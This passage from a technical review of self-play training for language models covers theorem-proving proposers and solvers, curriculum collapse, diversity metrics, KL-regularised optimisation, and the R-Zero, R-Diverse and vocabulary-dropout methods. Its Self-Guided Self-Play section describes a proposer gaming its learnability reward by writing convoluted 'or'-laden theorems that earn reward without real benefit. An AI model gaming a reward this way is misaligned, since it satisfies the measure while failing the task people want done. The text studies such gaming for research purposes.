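Chen and Li also explain why counting the theorems a solver can prove is a poor way to detect this. They model theorems as points in a network, linking those that any solver would find about equally hard. If the network is well enough connected and their other assumptions hold, even a proposer that moves through it at random makes the number of provable theorems grow exponentially. But many of the new theorems may be minor variations, such as increasingly complicated arithmetic, so a solver can prove more and more proposed theorems without getting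 closer to the ones people want it to prove.

### Self-Guided Self-Play

The best-documented case of proposer gaming comes from Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), which Luke Bailey and colleagues at Stanford describe in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. To find out why self-play stops improving during long runs, they trained for longer than in most earlier studies, in some runs for about 200 rounds. They measured success by the share of a fixed set of 3,323 Lean theorems that the solver had proved at least once.

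The theorems came from a large collection of mathematics problems that software had translated into Lean. Bailey and colleagues removed problems that existing provers solved easily and problems that a prover showed to be false by proving their negation. They then took a random sample of 5,000 and dropped any that GPT-5 mini labeled unprovable.

SGS uses three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write Lean proofs. One is the solver and another is the proposer. The third, called the Guide, judges the proposer's theorems and doesn't change during self-play. A round works as follows:

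1. For every target theorem that the solver hasn't yet proved, the proposer sees the theorem and writes a simpler, related one that should help to prove it.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each target theorem and each proposed theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts.
4. The proposer trains on a reward that combines the solve rate with the Guide's score.

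The proposer's reward is R_solve × R_guide, rescaled to between 0 and 1 within each batch. R_solve is Absolute Zero's reward, except that it is also 0 for the easiest 30% of problems in the batch.

For R_guide, the Guide gives three ratings. Relevance to the target theorem runs from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion runs from 0 to 4, and redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises and 0 otherwise. The score is then:

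R_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

If complexity is 3 or 4, the score is 0 regardless of the other ratings. A theorem that the solver proves once in eight attempts has an R_solve of 0.875. If it is directly useful for the target (relevance 4), with a simple conclusion and no unnecessary premises, the Guide scores it 7 and its reward before rescaling is 6.1. An equally hard theorem whose conclusion is tangled enough for a complexity rating of 3 or 4 has a reward of 0.

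The formula penalizes low relevance less than low clarity. A simple, clearly written theorem unrelated to the target can have a relevance of 1 and still score 4 out of a possible 8.

Bailey and colleagues developed these criteria during a long test run by repeatedly reading the generated problems, identifying flaws, and changing the Guide's prompt to mark down problems with those flaws. So people had to discover what the judging model should penalise.

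### Training without the Guide

To find out what the Guide prevented, Bailey and colleagues ran the same system with R_solve as the proposer's only reward. The proposer still received an unsolved theorem each time. As training went on, the share of proposed theorems whose conclusions were several statements joined by "or" rose to over 80%, compared with fewer than 10% of the target theorems. Conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the average length in the target set.

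In one published comparison, two proposers started from the same target theorem about the side lengths of a triangle. At round 195, the one trained with the Guide wrote a version that assumed a particular ordering of the sides, a useful case to consider when proving the original. The one trained without the Guide wrote a convoluted statement full of "or"s.

Two properties of "or" probably explain why theorems that use it earn so much reward. First, "A or B or C" is true if any one of its parts is true, so a proposer can add B and C to A to reduce the risk of writing a false theorem, which would earn nothing. Second, each false part is a possible dead end for the solver, so the proposer can add more of them to lower the solve rate without making the theorem unprovable.

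About 4 million proof attempts into the run, the proposer without the Guide began producing many more theorems that the solver could train on. The solver did not start proving target theorems faster, as it should have if all such theorems were equally useful, and it remained behind the solver trained with the Guide. This fits the definition of gaming well, since the proposer got better at earning its reward with no visible benefit on the targets.

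With the Guide, the share of "or" conclusions and the average length stayed close to those of the target theorems. However, the Guide is specifically instructed to give a high complexity rating to conclusions with several unrelated "or" clauses, and that rating sets the reward to 0. The result shows that a fixed judge can suppress a flaw that people have already noticed, but it is weaker evidence about flaws that nobody has thought to include in the instructions.

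The other two comparisons changed the proposer more drastically:

| Version | Result on the target theorems |
| --- | --- |
| Full SGS | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer, with no training of its own | Worse than no Guide, better than ordinary reinforcement learning |
| No Guide, and the proposer never sees the unsolved theorems | No better than ordinary reinforcement learning |

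Ordinary reinforcement learning here means training the solver on the target theorems alone, with no proposer.

The frozen proposer can't learn to game the reward, but it also can't adapt as the solver improves. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorems the proposer wrote, and fewer of them were useful for training over time. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, also used a frozen proposer.

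In the last version, the proposer always received the same prompt, which asked for an interesting theorem from a random area of mathematics. It learned to write many difficult but provable theorems, but Bailey and colleagues found them completely useless for proving more of the targets. The theorems might have been useless even before the proposer was trained, so it isn't clear how much of this failure was due to gaming and how much to the proposer not knowing the targets.

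This version differs from the "no Guide" version only in that the proposer doesn't see the unsolved theorems. Showing them to the proposer therefore accounted for the entire advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning that remained without the Guide. No version had the Guide but not the unsolved theorems, which makes sense because the Guide needs a target to judge relevance.

### How much harm did the gaming do?

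The "or" theorems are a striking failure, but they lowered the solver's estimated ceiling by only 1.6 points, from 67.1% to 65.5%, which is about 53 theorems. Each ceiling is an estimate of the share of theorems the solver would prove with unlimited training. Bailey and colleagues obtained these estimates by fitting an S-shaped curve to the share of theorems proved so far against the logarithm of the number of proof attempts.

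This gap may not be real. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve for the full system 100 times, using a random half of the data each time, the ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. They advise caution about differences smaller than that. If the other curve is equally uncertain and the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is about 1.6 points, as large as the gap. Refitting also doesn't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

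The version with the Guide was ahead throughout training, which makes it more plausible that the Guide helps. But the curves count every theorem proved so far, so an early lead tends to persist. That version was also ahead before the surge of extra theorems at around 4 million attempts, so at least some of its early lead may have come from rewarding relevant theorems rather than from preventing the later collapse.

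The proposer without the Guide, trained on the solve rate alone, learned to write bloated theorems but still did better than the frozen one over the run as a whole. Gaming reduced the benefit of training the proposer but didn't eliminate it.

Bailey and colleagues argue that this kind of gaming is why self-play stops improving, but it seems to be only part of the explanation, because even with the Guide, their fitted curve levels off with about a third of the theorems unproved. Some may be unprovable because of translation errors that the filters missed, but proving the rest will take something that better proposer rewards haven't yet provided.

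Lean and the unsolved theorems probably limited the harm in SGS. Lean prevented the proposer from earning reward with wrong answers, and the unsolved theorems kept its problems near useful subjects even when the reward didn't take subject into account. The harm could be greater in systems without these protections. The version of SGS that never saw the unsolved theorems lost the whole benefit of self-play, although it still had Lean.

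*CompassPlay* later adapted the same system so that the proposer started from theorems the solver had already proved. In a single run with 1 − s as the proposer's only reward, the solver had proved 2,010 of the 3,323 targets by round 150, so the reward didn't prevent substantial progress. A proposer can also game rewards that don't use the solve rate. In the same experiments, a proposer rewarded for similarity to a seed theorem's proof learned to copy the theorem.

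The full SGS system produced a good solver. After 6.3 million attempts, the solver had proved more of the target theorems than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved with four attempts at each. The comparison favors the SGS solver, a smaller model that had trained on these theorems and had well over a thousand attempts at the ones that were hard for it.

A better sign that the proposed theorems helped is that SGS eventually proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning hadn't proved after 4 million attempts. SGS had 8 million attempts, but it made steady progress on these targets from the start.

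Bailey and colleagues also looked at the last 300 theorems that SGS proved. As the solver got closer to proving one of these targets, more of the theorems that the proposer had written for that target became suitable for training. They see this as consistent with the proposed theorems being useful stepping stones. The same pattern would appear if the solver was getting better at that area of mathematics for some other reason, since both the target and the related theorems would become easier.

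### When the solver leaves the proposer without reward

A learnability reward can also fail because the solver becomes too predictable. Bailey and colleagues discovered this when they switched the solver's training to CISPO, an algorithm that compares attempts within a group as GRPO does. Their own method reinforces correct proofs of theorems that the solver proves at most half the time.

With CISPO, the solver's entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are, fell rapidly. The solver began to give almost the same proof each time it tried a theorem, so its eight attempts tended to all succeed or all fail. Solve rates therefore clustered at 0 and 1, where the proposer earns nothing. Without a reward to learn from, the proposer didn't improve, and the system reached essentially the same ceiling as CISPO without self-play.

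A proposer can also write useful theorems and receive no reward for them, which is almost the opposite of gaming. Suppose the solver would prove a theorem in two of eight attempts if it varied its approach. That theorem can be just what the solver needs to practise, but if the solver always tries the same failing proof, the solve rate is 0 and the theorem looks impossible.

With the original method, the solver's entropy stayed stable and the proposed theorems had a wide range of solve rates. When the same method was run without a proposer, entropy fell gradually, so Bailey and colleagues suggest that new theorems help keep the solver's answers varied, which in turn gives the proposer something to learn from. They think CISPO could still work in self-play with an extra reward for entropy or a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, but they didn't test either.

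## Why the proposed problems become narrow

A proposer can write valid, useful problems and still limit how much the solver improves by writing too many of the same kind. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) calls this "curriculum collapse", in which the proposer concentrates on a small part of the problem space as training goes on. Both gaming and ordinary reinforcement learning with a sensible reward can cause it.

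### Three meanings of "diversity"

Papers on self-play use the word for at least three different things:

- **Entropy** is the randomness of the model's choice of the next token, a word or part of a word. It is 0 if one token is certain and ln 2, or about 0.69, if two are equally likely.
- **Variety of meaning** is how much the problems differ from each other in content.
- **Coverage** is how many of the wanted skills the problems exercise. Measuring it requires a list of those skills or a set of target problems.

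A proposer can have high entropy but almost no variety if it rewords one chain-rule exercise in a hundred ways. Even varied problems can fail to cover what the solver needs, such as when the proposer writes about chess openings and tax law for a solver stuck on calculus.

Entropy is the least informative measure of the problems themselves. In a failed run of *Search Self-play* (2025), which trains search agents, the proposer's entropy rose steadily while its rate of valid questions collapsed. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) made R-Zero's proposer choose its tokens more randomly. When the randomness was set high, the proposer couldn't fill a batch with valid question–answer pairs. The researchers also tried two training methods meant to keep entropy up. These ran normally, but the questions' length and other structural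 features stayed within 2% of those from ordinary training.

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) divides variety of meaning into three components: the number of kinds present, how evenly the items are spread among them, and how different the kinds are. Of the 21 measures the paper compares, the most commonly used is the average distance between pairs of items, which did worse than several alternatives on all three components.

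### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that estimates how many effectively different items a set contains. For n problems, the calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a function that gives the similarity of any two problems, with 1 for identical problems and 0 for unrelated ones.
2. Put the similarities in an n × n matrix K and divide every entry by n.
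3. Find the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of K/n. They are never negative and add up to 1, like a set of probabilities.
4. Calculate exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), counting 0 ln 0 as 0.

For two identical problems, every entry of K/2 is ½. The eigenvalues are 1 and 0, the exponent is 0, and the score is e⁰ = 1. For two unrelated problems, K/2 has ½ on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Both eigenvalues are ½, the exponent is ln 2, and the score is 2. For two problems with a similarity of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is about 1.75.

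The score also depends on how evenly the kinds occur. A set with 90 copies of one problem and 10 copies of an unrelated one scores 1.38, not 2.

Self-play papers usually compute the similarities from embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The Vendi score can therefore change with the choice of embedding. It also doesn't measure coverage, because it doesn't compare the problems with any reference set. Friedman and Dieng recommend using it alongside a measure of quality.

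### Why one kind of problem takes over

Suppose the proposer writes problems of kind i with probability pᵢ, and these earn an average reward of rᵢ. Its expected reward is the weighted average Σ pᵢrᵢ, which is largest when all the weight is on the kind with the highest reward. The proposer therefore does best by writing only that kind, however small its lead. A kind that earns 0.60 should displace one that earns 0.59 as completely as it would displace one that earns nothing.

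Many training methods soften this with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If qᵢ is the starting probability of kind i and β is the weight of the penalty, training maximises

Σ pᵢrᵢ − β Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The second sum is the KL divergence from the starting model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the optimum. Differentiating with respect to pᵢ, with a constant c to make the probabilities add up to 1, gives

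rᵢ − β(ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) + 1) + c = 0.

Since c is the same for every kind, ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) equals rᵢ/β plus a constant. The optimal pᵢ is therefore the starting probability qᵢ times exp(rᵢ/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Take four topics that are equally likely at the start and earn slightly different rewards:

| Topic | Reward | Starting share | Optimum at β = 0.1 | Optimum at β = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
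| Algebra | 0.60 | 25% | 45.5% | 99.3% |
| Geometry | 0.55 | 25% | 27.6% | 0.7% |
| Probability | 0.50 | 25% | 16.7% | 0.005% |
| Number theory | 0.45 | 25% | 10.2% | 0.00003% |
| Effective number of topics | | 4 | 3.5 | 1.04 |

The last row gives the Vendi score when problems on the same topic count as identical and problems on different topics count as unrelated. With the stronger penalty, about 46% of the problems are algebra and the mixture is still fairly varied. With the weaker penalty, nearly all the problems are algebra, even though algebra's lead over geometry is only 0.05.

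GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, in reinforcement learning generally, linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. An algorithm that loses diversity may therefore be optimising its objective correctly.

The right-hand column is more realistic. Dineen and colleagues used β = 0.01 in their R-Zero experiments. GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group, which magnifies small differences in reward. In a group with one problem on each of the four topics, the standard deviation is about 0.056, so a nominal β of 0.1 acts like a β of about 0.006. However, these are the distributions that training moves towards, and a run of a few hundred steps may stop well short of them.

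If two topics earn the same reward, the penalty preserves their starting ratio, so a topic that starts out 100 times as common as another is still 100 times as common at the optimum. That can be a problem too, because some models start out narrow. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu and colleagues had several models write 1,000 queries each without any examples. The queries from DeepSeek-V4 had a Vendi score of 12.0 and those from GPT-5.5 had 11.1, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2 scored lower. Prompts that drew on a whole dataset of human-written instructions raised the score to 29.1.

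Without a penalty, training can favour one topic over another that earns the same reward. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a model that chooses among outcomes. Training pushes each outcome by its probability times its advantage. If two topics are equally good and better than the rest, but one has a probability of 40% and the other 20%, the more common topic gets twice the push and its lead grows. If all topics earn the same, every advantage is zero and the probabilities don't change.

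Sinha and colleagues also trained an agent with GRPO on a grid with four equally good regions. The agent ended up going mostly to one of them, despite an extra reward for entropy.

Rewarding the proposer for the average score of a whole batch doesn't prevent this narrowing. In the four-topic example, a batch of 64 algebra problems averages 0.60, and a batch with 16 problems on each topic averages 0.525. The expected batch average is the same weighted sum as before, so it has the same optimum.

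To favour a mixture of problems, the reward for each one has to depend on the others in the batch, so that the tenth algebra problem earns a smaller reward than the first. Adding a novelty term does this directly. Rewarding the solver's progress after training on the whole batch might do it indirectly, since the solver probably learns less from 64 similar problems than from 64 different ones.

### When the solver catches up

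So far the rewards have been fixed, but a learnability reward changes as the solver learns. Under Absolute Zero's formula, algebra's reward of 0.60 means the solver gets 40% of the algebra problems right. If practice raises its accuracy to 55%, the reward drops to 0.45 and geometry becomes the best topic. At β = 0.01, the new optimum is 99% geometry.

A proposer that keeps moving between topics in this way might have an effective number of topics close to 1 in any one batch but nearly 4 over the whole run, because it eventually covers all four. Measuring at a single checkpoint can therefore make the training look narrower than it was.

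This movement produces a curriculum if the solver retains what it has learned and each kind of problem prepares it for the next. If it forgets algebra while training on geometry, its solve rate on algebra falls back to 40%, algebra problems earn 0.60 again, and the proposer returns to them. The proposer could then alternate between the two topics indefinitely, earning good rewards while the solver relearns the same things. Cycling is a familiar problem in game-playing systems, and Dineen and colleagues note that developers reduce it by training agents against a wider mix of opponents.

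If the solver can't master the kind of problem the proposer favours, as with the hidden coin flip, the reward never falls and gives the proposer no incentive to switch to other kinds. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the learnable information in a set of problems, which a model can capture as reusable patterns, from the rest, which looks random to it. The boundary depends on the model's size and how much computation it can use, so a kind of problem that is noise to a small solver could be good practice for a larger one.

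The proposer can also stay on one kind of problem if that kind has endless harder versions, such as long multiplication. As the solver improves, the proposer can make the problems harder without changing the topic. The theorems full of "or"s in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* may be another example.

Training can shift the proposer towards a topic that earns more reward only if the proposer sometimes generates problems on that topic. At the β = 0.01 optimum in the table, a batch of 64 problems has only a 35% chance of including any geometry, and a probability problem appears about once in 22,000 proposals. If every problem in a group is algebra that the solver has already mastered, they all earn about the same low reward and GRPO has little to reinforce. The penalty pulls the proposer back towards its starting mixture, but only weakly when β is small.

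Something like this seems to have happened when Dineen and colleagues ran R-Zero for five rounds with 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. Between the first and second rounds, the solver's average score on the proposed questions rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for the larger. (They label this "mean difficulty" but compare it with an upper limit on solver accuracy, so higher values mean easier questions.) The proposer's entropy and Vendi score then levelled off.

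By the final round, only 12% of the smaller model's questions and 6% of the larger one's were in the range that earns a reward, between 0.3 and 0.7. The solver had learned to answer the proposer's questions, but the proposer kept producing similar ones. Simple reward maximisation can't explain this, because most of those questions earned nothing. A better explanation is that the proposer narrowed its questions too early and got stuck, though the experiment doesn't test this directly.

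Huang and colleagues' finding that R-Zero's questions get harder for a fixed solver doesn't contradict this, because the current solver may improve faster than the questions get harder. Liu and colleagues likewise warn that a proposer that doesn't keep up with the solver may eventually produce trivial problems. Measures of repeated wording stayed flat throughout Dineen and colleagues' runs, so they would have missed the change.

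Some proposers keep their problems varied. In the successful runs of *Search Self-play*, questions became harder while the mix of topics stayed balanced, according to an algorithm that sorts questions into topics by their vocabulary. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) reports that the arithmetic problems written by a proposer that kept learning were more varied than a set of 6,400 generated before training.

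The arithmetic comparison can't separate the effect of training the proposer from the effect of asking for many problems at once. The learning proposer wrote one problem at a time, while the model wrote the fixed set in batches of 16.

### Entropy in Absolute Zero

Chae and colleagues tracked entropy while training Absolute Zero on 3- and 7-billion-parameter coding models, and it fell in both, at different rates. When they separated the two roles, the proposer's entropy stayed higher than the solver's throughout. This may only be because there are more reasonable ways to continue a new problem than a correct solution.

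They also trained a 3-billion-parameter version without updating it for the proposer role, and it kept more of its entropy. They attribute this to the full system updating the model for both roles, which doubles the pressure on it. The proposer in this version is only loosely "frozen", because it shares its weights with the solver and so still changes as the solver learns.

Replacing Absolute Zero's reward with one that peaks at a 50% solve rate had little effect on entropy, so the loss of entropy doesn't seem to depend much on which difficulty earns the most reward. Chae and colleagues suggest that encouraging the proposer to be more diverse could sustain entropy and improve results, but they didn't test this. They also describe the proposer's curriculum as diverse, but they measured its entropy and difficulty, not its coverage or how varied the problems were in meaning.

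### Narrowing without a proposer

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which has no proposer, also reduces entropy. Dineen and colleagues used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the human-written problems in GSM8K. They rewarded only answers that matched the known one, and such a reward is hard to hack. Within 100 training steps, the model's entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.10, which is roughly equivalent to going from 1.8 equally likely choices for each token to 1.1.

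*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why this happens with right-or-wrong rewards. Ideally, training would remove the wrong answers and keep all the right ones in their original proportions. A real network may be unable to represent that distribution exactly. If the penalty is weak, training then drifts towards a distribution the network can represent, in which it gives a few correct answers almost every time.

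The loss often shows up in pass@k as well. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call it a central paradox of RLVR that pass@k often falls while pass@1 rises.

Earlier training stages can reduce diversity more than reinforcement learning does. Developers usually train a model first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on pairs of better and worse answers, often with DPO. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracked two model lines through post-training. Supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity in one line and 38% in the other, where DPO then caused the main drop. The reinforcement learning stage made the answers more uniform in wording but more varied in meaning.

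*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found a drop at every stage for OLMo-2-7B, including reinforcement learning. The two studies used different measures, which may explain why they disagree about the last stage.

Both studies looked at how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary, which is similar to the situation of a proposer that always receives the same instruction to write a problem. Their results suggest that a proposer built on a chat model may write less varied problems than one built on a base model, even before the self-play reward has any effect.

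A fall in a proposer's entropy is therefore poor evidence of reward hacking. A better test is to change the reward and keep the training procedure the same. When Sundaram and colleagues did this, proposers lost most of their variety under a learnability reward but not under a progress reward, so reinforcement learning alone can't explain the loss. This doesn't prove that the proposers were gaming the learnability reward, though, because they would also converge on a useful kind of problem if it scored slightly higher.

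## Rewards for novelty and what they miss

An obvious fix is to reward the proposer for problems that differ from earlier ones, or to penalise repeats. How well this works depends on which earlier problems the system compares new ones with and how it measures similarity.

### Unlike which problems?

Comparing each problem only with the others in its batch takes the least compute and storage. A batch of 128 problems has 8,128 pairs, and the system can discard the problems once it has scored them. This stops the proposer from filling a batch with copies, but not from writing the same batch again next time.

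Comparing new problems with all past ones closes that gap, but the system has to store the past problems. If it keeps 8,000 problems from each of five rounds, scoring a new batch of 128 takes about 5 million comparisons. This is fast with embeddings but slow with a measure that reprocesses both texts for every pair.

*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* avoids the growing memory by sorting problems into a fixed set of clusters and keeping one running count for each. Problems in rarely used clusters get a larger reward. The method shrinks the old counts before adding each new batch, so a cluster that the proposer neglects gradually counts as rare again. The proposer then gets a larger reward for returning to it, which may help if the solver has begun to forget that kind of problem.

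A system can also compare new problems with a reference set, a fixed outside collection such as the exercises in a textbook. It has to embed this set only once. It can then reward problems that are far from the set, or problems that resemble parts of it the proposer hasn't covered yet. Only the second option encourages coverage, and someone has to choose a set that represents the skills they want.

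### R-Zero's repetition penalty

R-Zero compares problems within a batch and judges them by their wording. Huang and colleagues calculate the reward in five steps:

1. Give a reward of 0 to any output without the required question tags, and leave it out of the remaining steps.
2. For each pair of questions, calculate the BLEU score, a measure from machine translation of how many words and short word sequences two texts share. The distance between the questions is 1 − BLEU.
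3. Start with every question in its own group and keep merging the closest groups until none are closer than 0.5. The distance between two groups is the average over all pairs of questions across them.
4. Set each question's penalty to its group's share of the batch. In a batch of 128, a question in a group of 32 loses 0.25, and a question on its own loses 1/128.
5. Subtract the penalty from the difficulty reward, and replace any negative result with 0.

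This makes the reward for each problem depend on the others, so it can sustain a mixture of topics. The four topics from the previous section earned 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45. If the groups matched the topics exactly, then at shares of 32.5%, 27.5%, 22.5% and 17.5%, every topic would earn 0.275 after the penalty and none would have an advantage. The effective number of topics would be 3.9, whereas maximising the original reward leaves only one.

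In practice, the groups reflect phrasing rather than topic. A proposer with 20 equally common templates loses only 0.05 per question, even if all the templates test the same thing, and it can reuse them in the next batch. The penalty does help, since R-Zero lost most of the benefit of training its proposer when the penalty was removed. But in Dineen and colleagues' runs, the proposer narrowed early despite the penalty.

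### One equation in three settings

Consider three problems that a proposer might write:

- A gardener plants 3 equal rows of tulips and 5 extra tulips by the gate. There are 26 tulips in all. How many are in each row?
- A train 26 metres long has 3 identical carriages and a 5-metre engine. How long is each carriage?
- Mia spends £26 on 3 notebooks and a £5 pen. How much is one notebook?

All three problems reduce to 3x + 5 = 26, so x = 7, but every pair has a BLEU score below 0.05, and R-Zero would only start to group them at 0.5. If all 128 problems in a batch were this equation in settings as different as these, R-Zero's penalty would take 1/128 of a point from each problem's reward. A penalty that grouped problems by skill would be 1 for every problem and cancel the whole reward.

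A solver can still learn from a new setting, because a small model may be able to solve the equation but fail to extract it from the story about the train. Whether two problems need the same skill therefore depends on what is hard for the solver. But after dozens of such stories, most solvers will have little left to learn from another one.

### R-Diverse

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) traces R-Zero's later decline to two failures, which it calls diversity illusions. The "local" illusion comes from enforcing variety only within a batch, which lets the proposer return to problems from earlier rounds. In the "surface" illusion, as in the tulip example, problems are worded differently but require the same reasoning.

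The cycling was measured by having GPT-4o judge whether each new R-Zero question duplicated any of its three nearest predecessors. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% over training, while R-Zero's own repetition penalty fell. The percentages are probably too high, because GPT-4o was told to count two problems as duplicates if they use the same technique, such as the quadratic formula, and to favour "duplicate" when in doubt. Some of the rise would also happen without any cycling, because later questions have more past questions to match.

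The paper's examples of the surface illusion are less convincing. One set consists of three slightly different wordings of a problem about counting the arrangements of the letters in "MATHEMATICS" that keep the vowels apart. Their BLEU scores range from about 0.48 to 0.63, so R-Zero's penalty would group all three together if they appeared in the same batch. They came from different rounds, which makes them a better example of the local illusion. A pair of problems about painting rows of houses does fit, because they share little wording but both require counting the ways to colour a row so that no neighbours match.

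R-Diverse keeps R-Zero's difficulty reward and within-batch penalty and adds a penalty for resembling past problems. Its memory holds every earlier question on which between 30% and 80% of the solver's answers agreed. For a new question, the system finds its similarity to the closest stored question and its average similarity to all of them. The added penalty is

½ · max(0, closest − 0.5) + ½ · max(0, average − 0.25).

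The first term discourages copying a particular question, and the second discourages staying in a crowded region. If the closest similarity is 0.9 and the average is 0.35, the penalty is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. The difficulty reward is at most 0.5, so the question loses at least half of it. The solver still practises old problems, because the memory supplies 30% of its training problems to reduce forgetting.

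To compare skills rather than wording, R-Diverse has a 7-billion-parameter coding model translate each question into a Python function that solves it. The function must contain no comments, use generic names such as `x` and `n1`, and list the question's numbers separately from the calculation. The function for the tulip problem might return `(n3 - n2) / n1`, while the one for the train problem might return `(n1 - n3) / n2` because that problem gives its numbers in a different order. A second model turns the functions into embeddings, which should be less sensitive to such small differences than a text comparison would be. Both penalties use the similarity between these embeddings.

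The system never runs the code, so translating a question into code doesn't check whether the question makes sense. The coding model even has instructions to guess the intended logic of a flawed question and write a clean function for it.

Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. The averages were:

| | Before training | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
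| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion parameters, R-Zero | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| 4 billion parameters, R-Diverse | 42.6 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| 8 billion parameters, R-Zero | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 |
| 8 billion parameters, R-Diverse | 49.2 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

After three rounds the two methods are close. Huang and colleagues report a score of 49.9 for the smaller R-Zero model at that point in their main table, and using that score would halve R-Diverse's lead. The gap becomes large later, when R-Zero gets worse and R-Diverse keeps improving. When Li and colleagues included three general reasoning benchmarks in the average, R-Diverse's best result was about 2 points above R-Zero's for both models.

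The new penalties didn't stop the proposer from adjusting difficulty. In each round, the solver that the proposer trained against got between 47% and 51% of the questions right, graded against GPT-4o's answers. The questions also became harder. The first-round solver got 55% of the first round's questions right but only 41% of the fifth round's.

Removing parts of the system lowered the smaller model's mathematics average:

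| Version | Mathematics average |
| --- | --- |
| Full system | 52.6 |
| No replay of old problems | 51.2 |
| No embedding of the code | 51.1 |
| No translation into code | 50.8 |
| No code-based comparison at all | 50.5 |
| No memory penalty | 49.9 |
| No memory penalty and no replay | 49.6 |

The memory penalty seems to matter most, but the smaller differences are hard to interpret. On one of the seven benchmarks, the 2025 AIME competition, the full system scored 2.2 after the second round and 16.0 after the fourth. That change alone moves the average by 2 points, more than several of the removals did. The gap of nearly 10 points between R-Diverse and R-Zero after five rounds is much harder to attribute to chance.

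Comparing code was fast enough to be practical. A round with the smaller model took about 6 hours, versus 7.5 for R-Zero, although part of the saving came from an unrelated improvement to the training pipeline.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not extend to subjects that are hard to express as code. It may be most needed in those subjects. Yu and colleagues argue that where no program can check the answers, proposers tend to favour clean, familiar tasks and neglect rarer, demanding ones, such as those involving subtle metaphors.

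Code can also be a misleading guide to the mathematical skill a problem requires. Many questions that ask for the smallest number with some property have a Python solution that tries 1, 2, 3 and so on until one works. Two such questions could have almost identical code but require different ideas from a solver that has to reason its way to the answer.

### Vocabulary dropout

Novelty rewards are one of several ways to encourage variety. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys exploration methods, including intrinsic motivation, the family to which novelty rewards belong, and changes to how a model samples its output. Vocabulary dropout, from Dineen and colleagues, changes how the proposer samples its output without changing its reward.

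Before each batch, the method blocks the proposer from using a random 15% or 25% of the tokens in the vocabulary, except those needed for formatting. If "cookies" is blocked, the proposer has to find another word or write about something else. The blocked tokens change with each batch, so the proposer can't settle on a fixed substitute. The restriction applies both while the proposer trains and while it writes the solver's problems.

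Dineen and colleagues added this to R-Zero and trained for five rounds, with three runs of each version. Unlike the original R-Zero, their solver trained on the proposer's stated answers instead of majority votes. These are the averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

| | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| R-Zero | 38.3 | 39.4 |
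| With 15% of tokens removed | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| With 25% of tokens removed | 36.5 | 43.8 |

The main result is the larger model's gain of 4.4 points. More than four fifths of that gain comes from three competition tests with only 100 problems in total. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the model scored slightly lower than with ordinary R-Zero.

Removing 25% of the tokens made the questions more varied. The Vendi score for the pooled questions from all five rounds rose from 42 to 57 for the larger model and from 52 to 70 for the smaller one. But for the smaller model, the version with the most varied questions produced a less accurate solver than R-Zero alone.

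A likely reason is that dropout made the questions more varied but their stated answers less often correct. In the last round, the share of questions whose stated answer GPT-4.1-mini judged correct was about 6 points lower with dropout for both models. For the larger model, dropout made up for this by placing many more questions in the difficulty range that the solver trains on. The number of questions in that range with correct answers doubled, from 163 to 325. For the smaller model, that number stayed about the same, at 275 without dropout and 269 with it.

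The larger model may therefore have improved partly because it had more good problems, rather than more varied ones. Two other methods, which barely changed the questions' length and structure, also raised its average to about 41.5. To test the questions separately, Dineen and colleagues kept only those whose answers GPT-5 mini confirmed, then trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on each method's remaining questions. The model scored 41.3 with the dropout questions and 38.2 with R-Zero's. Wrong answers therefore can't explain the whole gap, but a difference in the number of confirmed questions could still have contributed.

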